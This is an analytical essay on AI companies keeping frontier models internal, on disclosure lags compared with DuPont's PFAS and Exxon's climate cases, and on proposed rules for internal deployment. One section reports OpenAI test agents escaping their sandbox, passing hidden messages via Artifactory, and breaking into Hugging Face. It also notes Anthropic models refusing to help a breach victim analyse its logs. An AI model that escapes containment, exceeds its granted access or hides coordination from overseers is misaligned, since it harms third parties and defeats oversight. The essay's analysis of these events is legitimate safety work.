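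Hirshleifer's speculators profit by buying before good news comes out, but Anthropic was selling shares. If news of the proof would have raised their price, keeping quiet until after the sale cost the company money. A more suspicious reading is that good news just after the sale would support the price for remaining shareholders, presumably including staff. The news had no obvious lasting effect of that kind. The company's value fell from a peak of $2 trillion on the first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, though AI shares in general were falling too. There is no public evidence that anyone traded on the news.

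Alpöge raised the issue himself, calling the timing "horrible" and the cynical view of it false. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" and that Anthropic's leadership agreed with him about how to proceed. He didn't say what the constraint was. American securities rules limit what a company may say publicly around a share sale, so a legal restriction is plausible. Anthropic did not answer a request for comment, WFTV reports.

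The proof has held up so far. It runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement matches the real problem. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics made this check on 21 November and certified both the statement and the proof. That certificate covers the original hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

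Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet, though Alpöge plans to write it up properly. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. The prize's conditions include a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The public could therefore check the result within a day of hearing about it, but still cannot use the model that helped find it. Other mathematicians who want to work the same way have to use weaker models or wait.

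### Who chose the first users

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and Understanding AI reports that it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, worked with Anthropic directly in Project Glasswing. The aim was to repair software flaws before the public, including criminals, could use models this capable. Anthropic promised $100 million of free use.

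The model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. But according to Anthropic, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when it announced the project. Later in April, Mozilla said that a single new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) accepts the complaint that Anthropic was centralising AI and shutting out honest users, but thinks nobody could have expected it to sell such a tool to everyone. Mint also considers the approach sensible and notes that Google joined despite competing with Anthropic, which suggests the threat was credible. But Mint points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and benefits if people believe the model is extraordinary. Once the free use runs out,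 participants will pay five times the price of the company's previous best model.

Project Glasswing also affects governments that keep zero-days secret, because a partner that repairs one unknowingly disables a weapon. Mint suggests that the project, if successful, could disable many of America's cyber-weapons. If so, giving the tool to chosen defenders extends Anthropic's exclusive period and ends those of governments that held the repaired zero-days.

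In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for U.S. officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. According to the Gorge News Center, the order described participation as voluntary, and the framework was still unfinished later that month.

The government also acted outside the framework. A few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Two weeks later, Fable 5 was still unavailable.

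Officials feared that hackers could use such models against critical computer networks. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, partly blamed Amodei, saying he had come to Washington in April and basically described Mythos as a cyber-weapon. Sacks thought the warning had alarmed everyone but contained some truth.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said almost nobody in his field thought the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. In *AI #173*, thezvi argued that no fix could satisfy the government, because repairing code and attacking it take the same skill. He said Anthropic could either let users get round its filters or make Fable bad at programming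 in general.

In late June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, limited access to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name them. It said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, but admitted that combining it with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It accepted the arrangement as temporary and said government approval should not become the normal route to release.

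Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her criticism is hard to answer, since the public didn't know who the customers were or why they were chosen. Anthropic had also chosen who got access without a public process, but it named major partners and said what they were supposed to do.

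| Model or programme | Who chose the users | How many | What is known about them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations | Build or maintain critical software; several named |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, with the administration's approval | About 20 customers | Not named |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Google | More than 650 partners | Vetted defenders; some named |

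Google publishes the most detailed rules. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company checks the background of every organisation that applies. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and must not share or resell it. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* lists suitable applicants, such as operators of energy, health and telephone networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. Organisations apply through Google's cloud sales staff. This helps Google win customers, but it may put off a small charity or a volunteer who maintains one widely used program.

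In all three cases, large organisations had the best chance of getting access. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, since one fix from Microsoft reaches a billion computers. A hospital or a small town has to wait for its suppliers to send fixes and then install them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company loses much of its exclusive hold on a capability when somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model, and nobody can then choose who uses that model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using a combined index of many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to eight months.

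These figures differ partly because they measure different things. A combined index measures general ability, so the lag in one skill, such as hacking, may be longer or shorter than the average. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests, so the lag in real work may be longer than the lag in scores.

| Estimated lag | When an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, counting from April 2026 |
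| --- | --- |
| 3 months | July 2026 |
| 4 to 8 months | August to December 2026 |
| 12 months | April 2027 |

The count should arguably start in February, when Anthropic already had the model, which would move every date forward by two months.

It is unclear whether any open-weight model has caught up. The general scores suggest that a large gap remained in November. Hindustan Times reports a score of 46, 13 points below Carbon, for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the parameters of earlier Kimi models. But Carbon was the leader in November, when Mythos Preview was already seven months old. Stamos's claim that Chinese models posed the same risks as Fable suggests a smaller gap, but it concerned the findings in one analysis of a model that already had limits on hacking.

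A convincing answer would require running the same hacking tests on both models, including the hard step of turning a flaw into a working attack. The result matters for Project Glasswing because its partners' head start ends when attackers can download a comparable model, whatever Anthropic does with its own models.

### Will the gap keep widening?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects companies to stop releasing anything close to their best. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives several reasons:

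- When research speeds up, the same delay in months covers more progress.
- Releasing a model takes a lot of work that does not help research. A company has to build filters against misuse, prepare secure versions for its cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for ordinary tasks such as making slides.
- Each new release may anger the public or the government, especially once AI starts to replace office workers, which he says has not happened yet.
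- The reward for releasing shrinks. A company would earn far more in the long run by being first to build superintelligence than by selling a little more use of its current model.

He concludes that the leading company will be tempted to focus on recursive self-improvement and leave the public with older models. He wants companies to release a model to the public before they may use it to build the next one.

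His first reason is that, at the speed-ups METR considers plausible for Anthropic, a four-month delay leaves the public behind by as much progress as used to take about 5 to 12 months.

There is less evidence for his claim that the delay is growing. GPT-4 took about seven months to reach the public and Mythos about four. Google has shortened the time between announcing a model and selling it, and Neon went on sale as soon as it was announced. But companies have also kept some models back, which supports his claim. These facts are compatible if companies sell their second-best models quickly while holding much better ones. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening, because companies don't publish the dates on which their models finished training.

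The June directive supports his point about governments. It came within days of Fable's public release, whereas Anthropic had had Mythos Preview since February, and its partners had had access since April, without a similar order. A company that wants to avoid trouble could conclude that it is safer not to release a model publicly.

Internal use also faces fewer rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Calvin also pointed to the company's heavy use of computing power to speed up its own research.

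Patel's weakest reason is probably the one about money. Frontier research is expensive, and sales help to pay for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April, according to Mint. A company that sold only old models would lose customers to rivals such as Google. Amodei describes holding Mythos back as a sacrifice in which Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also says that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices.

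On the other hand, Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors in a single sale, so a company that can persuade investors might be able to forgo much of its revenue for a while. Competition also weakens if one company pulls far ahead, which is the case Patel has in mind. Google's quick releases show what a company does when it is trying to catch up, but they are little evidence of what it would do with a year's lead.

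Patel also claims that anyone who can't make a model safe for the public can't make it safe enough to build its successor, because the first problem is part of the second. This is only partly true, since a public model has to resist millions of strangers, some of whom want help with weapons, while a company can restrict an internal model to vetted staff. A filter that is too weak for public release might therefore be good enough for internal use.

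But keeping outsiders out does not reduce the risk that the model itself will deceive the people supervising it, which some of Mills's sources fear. An internal model may also have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the next model, which a public user would never get. Patel is right about that risk, and Anthropic's spokesperson said much the same.

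## Who learns about a technology's dangers first, and how late do others learn?

The holder of a new technology usually learns of its dangers before anyone else. Its researchers run the first tests, its employees are the first people exposed, and its customers complain to it when something goes wrong. Outsiders may not have a sample to test.

When only the company that holds a technology knows about a danger, it can profit from staying silent. Customers keep buying, regulators have no reason to step in, and injured people don't know whom to sue. The company also has a reason not to look too closely, because a study it funds can become evidence against it. But some companies gain by announcing a danger, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos.

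### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of chemicals that repel oil and water and break down very slowly. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, food packaging, treated fabrics and firefighting foam. DuPont, which made Teflon, and 3M, which made Scotchgard, produced most of the American supply. One of the best-studied PFAS is PFOA, which the companies called C8.

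Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared what the two companies knew with what scientists had published. They read all 39 documents in a collection at the University of California, San Francisco, dating from 1961 to 2006. Robert Bilott, the first lawyer to sue DuPont successfully over PFAS, had obtained the documents through litigation. To find published studies of PFAS toxicity, Gaber and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for the years 1940 to 2002. They got 595 results, only 66 from before 1980.

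| Finding | In company files | In public | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged livers in rats | 1961 | 1980s, when more animal studies reported liver damage | About 20 years or more |
| Eye defects in workers' babies and in unborn rats | 1981 | After 2011, when medical journals first linked PFAS to birth defects | More than 30 years |
| Testicular tumours in rats | 1990 | 2011, as testicular cancer in people | About 21 years |

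In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist, Dorothy Hood, recommended handling the Teflon materials she had tested "with extreme care". By 1970 a company memo had described C8 as highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 DuPont's laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a closely related chemical, and both died within two days.

The most disturbing documents concern pregnant workers. A 1980 questionnaire from DuPont and 3M covered eight pregnancies at DuPont, and two of the babies were born with eye defects. Roughly 3% of all babies have a major birth defect, so the chance of two or more among eight is about 2%, which is suspicious but not proof. The stronger evidence was that the defects resembled ones already seen in animals. DuPont moved women out of the work areas concerned and presented this as a precaution. It told staff in a 1981 memo, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont."

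DuPont also avoided finding a problem by choosing a looser definition of normal test results. In 1978 its doctor reported that workers near Teflon had raised liver enzymes almost four times as often as workers elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories analyse the samples again, and their results followed the same trend. But the laboratories used different ranges for normal enzyme levels. DuPont used the more permissive range and said there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

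Gaber and colleagues say in their summary that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before public health researchers did. That period runs from a 1970 company finding in animals to 2011, when a court-ordered panel of scientists reported diseases in people. For liver damage in animals, the gap was closer to twenty years. Some company findings came out promptly. In 1980, for example, 3M's medical director published a paper reporting the chemicals in workers' blood, though he saw no ill effects.

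The collection is also small, and it came from a lawyer who was building a case against one of the companies, so it may leave out documents that make the companies look better. It may also lack some damaging documents. Gaber and colleagues found no sign in it that the companies paid for favourable research, but *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water*, a 2019 paper, quotes other industry documents that describe a strategy to "command the science".

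The penalties were small compared with the sales. DuPont paid $16.45 million in 2005 to settle the US government's complaint that it had failed to report what it knew. The company's revenue from PFOA was $1 billion a year, so the settlement cost it about six days' sales. More than 3,500 people later settled injury claims for $670.7 million, or about eight months' sales. These comparisons use revenue rather than profit, but the product had been on sale for decades, so a company might understandably expect to make more money by staying silent.

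### Exxon's accurate forecasts

Exxon had much less of a secret, though its case is often told as the same story. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, studied 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Of these, seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003 contained a total of 16 forecasts of global temperature. Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts.

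Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the temperatures measured from its publication to 2019. A forecast passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the predicted and actual trends included zero.

A forecast can fail this test because its estimate of fuel use was wrong, even if its climate science was perfect. A second test corrects for this by calculating how much warming the forecast implies for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The standard formula for the extra heat trapped, in watts per square metre, is 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration), which gives about 3.7 for a doubling. Dividing the predicted warming by the extra heat assumed in the forecast, then multiplying by 3.7, gives the implied warming per doubling. Supran and colleagues compared this with the actual figure.

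| Way of counting | Passed on warming over time | Passed on warming per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 16 forecasts | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 separate sets of forecasts | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The paper's main figure, that 63 to 83% of the forecasts were accurate, is the range across these four results. The company's scientists expected the world to warm by an average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists were forecasting at the time.

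Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. The company's forecasts averaged 67%. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Forecasts with wide margins of error pass more easily, and two of the forecasts that failed the first test gave no margins, so the pass rates depend partly on how the scientists presented their results. Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. But the documents are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

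Exxon's scientists made good forecasts because they were doing the same science as everyone else, often with academics, and they published some of their work. The public could have learned about global warming without Exxon, but it could not have known that the company's managers had heard the same thing from their own staff. A 1982 briefing, marked as proprietary and widely circulated among managers, included one of the better forecasts. Journalists found the internal memos in 2015, about 33 years later.

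Meanwhile the company cast doubt on the science. Its researchers had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Climate scientists would have learned very little from the memos, but publishing them would have made such claims much harder to believe.

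### OpenAI and Hugging Face

AI companies now face a similar choice over much shorter periods. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of about 900 tasks called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that the company never meant to release. They ran as agents that could act on their own for long stretches. Their environment had no direct internet access, and some safeguards were switched off.

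The agents found a way out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Some worked out that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems and copied private code.

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, which covers events from May onwards.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | When it told others | Time to notice | Time to tell |
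| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | By 26 May | Around 26 May, by one internal team | Public, 26 August at the latest | Days at most | Up to 92 days |
| Took administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | Artifactory's maker, 6 July | 1 to 9 days | 1 to 9 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Suspicious activity on 19 July, link to the break-in on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July | 8 to 9 days from the start | 1 to 2 days |
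| Used accounts on four other services | Roughly 8 to 13 July | After 21 July, probably | Public, 28 July | Unknown | A week at most, probably |

The first and last rows are the least certain. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, so part of the May story may have come out three weeks before the full report. OpenAI (2026) did not say when it found each of the four accounts. It said only that it had been finding such cases during its review and would keep notifying the services' owners.

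Nobody outside OpenAI has fully checked what the company knew and when. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the early warnings or the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack itself, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police. The public therefore heard about the attack from Hugging Face five days after it started, and learned the cause another five days later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts about ten days from the attack to OpenAI's confirmation, but by OpenAI's dates Hugging Face waited nine.

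Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. A safeguard that stops attackers from using a model can also stop a victim from using it to find out what happened.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell

Judging by these dates, OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in but reported it soon afterward. DuPont's scientists noticed liver damage early, but the company kept quiet for decades.

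OpenAI had warnings before July. On 27 June its security staff traced suspicious activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July others found that the agents had taken over Artifactory. The company fixed the problems it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but the next day agents found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the message board meant, and accepts that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

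OpenAI took 22 days from the alert of 27 June to realise that something serious was going on, or 54 days counting from 26 May. "The company knew" describes this poorly, because one team can know something that the people in charge do not. A rule that starts the clock when a company knows about a danger would also give the company a reason not to combine what its teams know.

Slow discovery and slow disclosure need different remedies. Better monitoring and a habit of passing warnings upwards speed up discovery. A duty to report doesn't help when a company hasn't noticed a problem, but it would have mattered a great deal at DuPont, which knew of a problem and didn't disclose it.

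A first announcement can also leave a lot out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not given a release date. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with the short update OpenAI published the next day. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

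Some of that time probably made the account more accurate. Hugging Face, which published faster, later had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A short early warning followed by a careful report seems better than either alone, as long as the warning is detailed enough for other possible victims to check their systems.

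The public can also learn of an AI company's worries by accident. In March 2026 a badly configured website at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the drafts described a coming wave of models able to exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 11 days after The Decoder's report. It evidently planned to tell the public anyway, so the leak shortened the wait only a little.

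The Hugging Face case came to light partly because the victim was a technology company with its own security team. A hospital or a small firm might not have noticed, and OpenAI might then have had less reason to investigate. Tables like the one above omit incidents that nobody notices or reports, so typical lags are probably longer than the ones outsiders can measure.

### Dangers that take many users to find

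Some dangers stay hidden from the holder too, because it can't test enough. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations:

- A team that tests 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing the fault.
- With 10,000 conversations, the chance is about 10%.
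- A million conversations, which a popular product can have within hours, will almost certainly include it, about ten times on average.

Outsiders also do things that testers don't think of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days users noticed that it flattered them excessively and praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company's measurements had looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery, although some testers had felt that something was off.

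Patel proposes that companies release a model before using it to build the next one. This amends Amodei's suggestion that they wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before such internal use. Patel expects public release during that time to help companies find and fix problems with a model's behaviour, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and stop one company from gaining too much power. He would still let companies take the time to build safeguards against a model's use for weapons and hacking, and let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research.

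That last concession weakens his case, because the public would never see how the model behaves when it does AI research. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) largely agrees with Patel but doubts that a few months of trouble-free public use are strong evidence that a model is safe for that work.

The Hugging Face attack supports that doubt. It happened during a test of raw hacking ability, with the public products' safeguards switched off. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, millions of people could have used the protected version for months without seeing what the unprotected one would do. But internal models are also the most likely to run without such safeguards, which supports Patel's point that companies worry about the wrong users.

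Many of the employees who spoke to Mills think the release is the danger. A safeguard that fails once in 100,000 attempts will hold through almost any internal test, but it will fail soon after a million people start trying to break it, and the people who find the fault can use it.

Public use is a good way to find faults when each failure does little damage and the company can repair the model quickly, as with the flattery. But if a model will help someone make a biological weapon, the company may not find out until a disaster happens. Outside testers can look for those faults instead, since a few hundred experts can make many more attempts than a company's own staff and have a reason to report what they find.

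A company that uses a model internally while delaying its release gives up outsiders' help in finding the model's faults. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from late in the four months Mythos spent inside Anthropic, warns against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use.

### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, which demands for openness often lump together. Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and long run. Sharing code and science, and possibly information about capabilities, could make the race between developers so close that none could take a precaution that took extra time or reduced performance without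 falling behind.

A safety technique usually helps everyone who adopts it, but rivals gain little from it beyond safer products. Rivals learn from news about capabilities how close they are and what is worth trying. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge usually made a disaster more likely.

Many findings reveal both a danger and a capability. If an AI company reports that its model can find flaws in every major browser, the report warns people who run browsers and also shows competitors that such a model is possible. Exxon's forecasts were only about danger, and they concerned the climate, whereas an AI company's warnings are mostly about its own product.

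Companies give several reasons for holding back safety findings, some better than others. OpenAI said that its investigation was unfinished, which was reasonable in July but would have become less so each month. Publishing details can also help attackers, as it can with software flaws. OpenAI named Artifactory a week after its first notice, once it had told the maker and the maker had begun work on a repair. Both of these reasons expire, but Anthropic's commercial reason for redacting METR's assessment does not, because a trade secret may be worth keeping for as long as the company exists.

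Telling a government instead of the public would meet most of these objections. But Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the American and British AI testing institutes tested models only before public release and could not track models that companies used internally.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing they used and what happened once people were using their models. The researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies between the two editions, so the lower average does not mean that each company became a third less open.

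The index scores companies on their main models, which the public can usually buy. A company could score well by documenting those models while disclosing nothing about a stronger one it uses only internally.

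## What rules could cover the period before public access?

California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report on models they use only internally, and the European Union's AI Act probably covers such models too. The United States has no federal law on the subject, only voluntary agreements. None of these measures limits how long a company may keep a model to itself or stops it from using the model to build the next one. Several people, including Amodei, want stricter rules.

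### What the law requires in December 2026

Regulators usually get involved when a company puts a product on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that lawmakers took the same approach to AI, where some of the riskiest uses happen before any sale. By contrast, government inspectors work inside American nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. Stix and colleagues found that rules on dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides also restrict who may use these inside the organisation that develops them.

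| Measure | Does it reach a model used only internally? | What companies report | To whom | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, by name | Summaries of the risks of internal use; serious incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, by name | Much the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours |
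| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once the company puts the system to its own use | A safety framework; serious incidents; a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market | EU AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Only if the company intends to release it | Voluntary access for testing | Federal officials | Up to 30 days before release |
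| White House accord, September 2026 | Left to the companies | Nothing by law | Each company's own auditor and board | No legal deadline |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's act became law that December and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Associated Press reported that the September accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Scripps News describes it as companies committing to police themselves. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315, and the main question about that bill is whether it covers internal use in terms that a company cannot define for itself.

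Stix and colleagues read more than 20 American and European laws and bills to see whether the word "deploy" could cover an AI model that never leaves the company. In most of them it could, and some definitions mentioned internal use outright. But a company's lawyers can argue for a narrower reading, and Kwon and Casper found three gaps that remain even where a law clearly includes internal use.

Some duties in California and New York depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word, so a company can decide whether a model that 50 researchers use every day counts. The EU exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, but a company could still argue that a model used to develop its successor is used only for research. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal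 bill introduced in September 2025, would not cover the period before release, because regulators could enforce it only after a company released a system to outsiders.

**Timing.** The rules are written as if a model changes little between reports, but a company can keep training an internal model and connecting it to other tools without issuing a new version. Neither state law specifies which changes require an update before the next quarterly summary, and in the EU the company judges whether a change is "material". By METR's central estimate, Anthropic now makes as much progress in the three months between summaries as it used to make in six.

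Officials know only what companies tell them. California gets confidential summaries without the test results behind them, and no independent party checks the summaries. New York's register lists the companies that build advanced models but not the models themselves. California protects some employees who report dangers, but the version of the New York act that Kwon and Casper read in January 2026 protected none. The federal bill would let regulators demand code, data and trained parameters, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular because officials need information that only oversight could force companies to hand over.

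Companies can also treat a legally required report as a formality. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He values the risk reports that AI companies publish, which often include things that embarrass the companies, but doubts that lawmakers could require a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face gives a rough test of the deadlines. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, so a deadline counted from that day would have changed nothing. If the clock had started with the alert of 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, during the break-in. When the clock starts therefore matters more than whether the limit is 3 days or 15. OpenAI might not have had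 to report the attack to California, because the state's definition of a serious incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers.

### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier of AI development. The fullest summary comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*:

- **Risk assessments** every time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, plus disclosure of serious incidents.
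- **Testing and auditing** by the government or by organisations it licenses, which could block internal training as well as public release.
- **Embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees.
- **A speed limit**, meaning a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing**, meaning capability thresholds that companies may not cross until safety and security have improved to match.

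The main change from existing law is that the rules would apply earlier. Companies would have to satisfy a reviewer before training or using a model, even if they didn't plan to sell it.

Amodei argued for embedded evaluators in his September essay. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with an employee's access could read what the company omits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but thezvi reports that evaluators are not getting all of it, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

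Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks all year, but such access may not be enough. Federal Reserve examiners identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators inside an AI company would need to report to someone with the power to act on their warnings. Amodei's testing principle would supply that power, which is a good reason to adopt it together with embedded evaluators.

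Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. Besides pausing releases and delaying the training of its next model, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and is now moving over 100 more, according to Parekh. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking its word.

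### How much would a waiting period slow a company down?

Amodei would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but work on safety and security can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

A company could continue its research with its previous model during the wait. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company would do work that would take 180 days without AI. With the new model, the same work would have taken 45 days, so the wait delays the company's research by 45 days. In general, a wait of W days delays research by W × (1 − m₁/m₂) days, where m₁ and m₂ are the speed-ups from the previous and the new model.

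| Speed-up from previous model → new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 → 2.5 | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 → 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 → 20 | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows development most when a new model is far better than the last, which is when slowing down is most useful. That fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running away. But a wait can't delay development by more than its own length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by at most 84 days, and six of 90 days by at most about a year and a half. Häggström says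 the offer of 14 days left him almost speechless, and he thinks the industry needs to stop altogether.

The wait also gives people time to study the new model before it starts shaping the next one. Fourteen days is very short for such study. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on one assessment, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects even to the longer periods, saying in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Amodei's proposals would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

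Another gap is that the wait applies only to research on future models. A company could use the new model from the first day to trade shares, design products or influence politicians.

### A model too dangerous to release

Patel's amendment to the waiting period would require companies to release a model for at least 90 days of public use before using it to build the next one.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and decides that it is too dangerous to release.

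| Rule | When the model may start work on its successor |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 15 January |
| Amodei's proposed law | 2 March to 1 April, unless an agency extends the wait or testers block the work |
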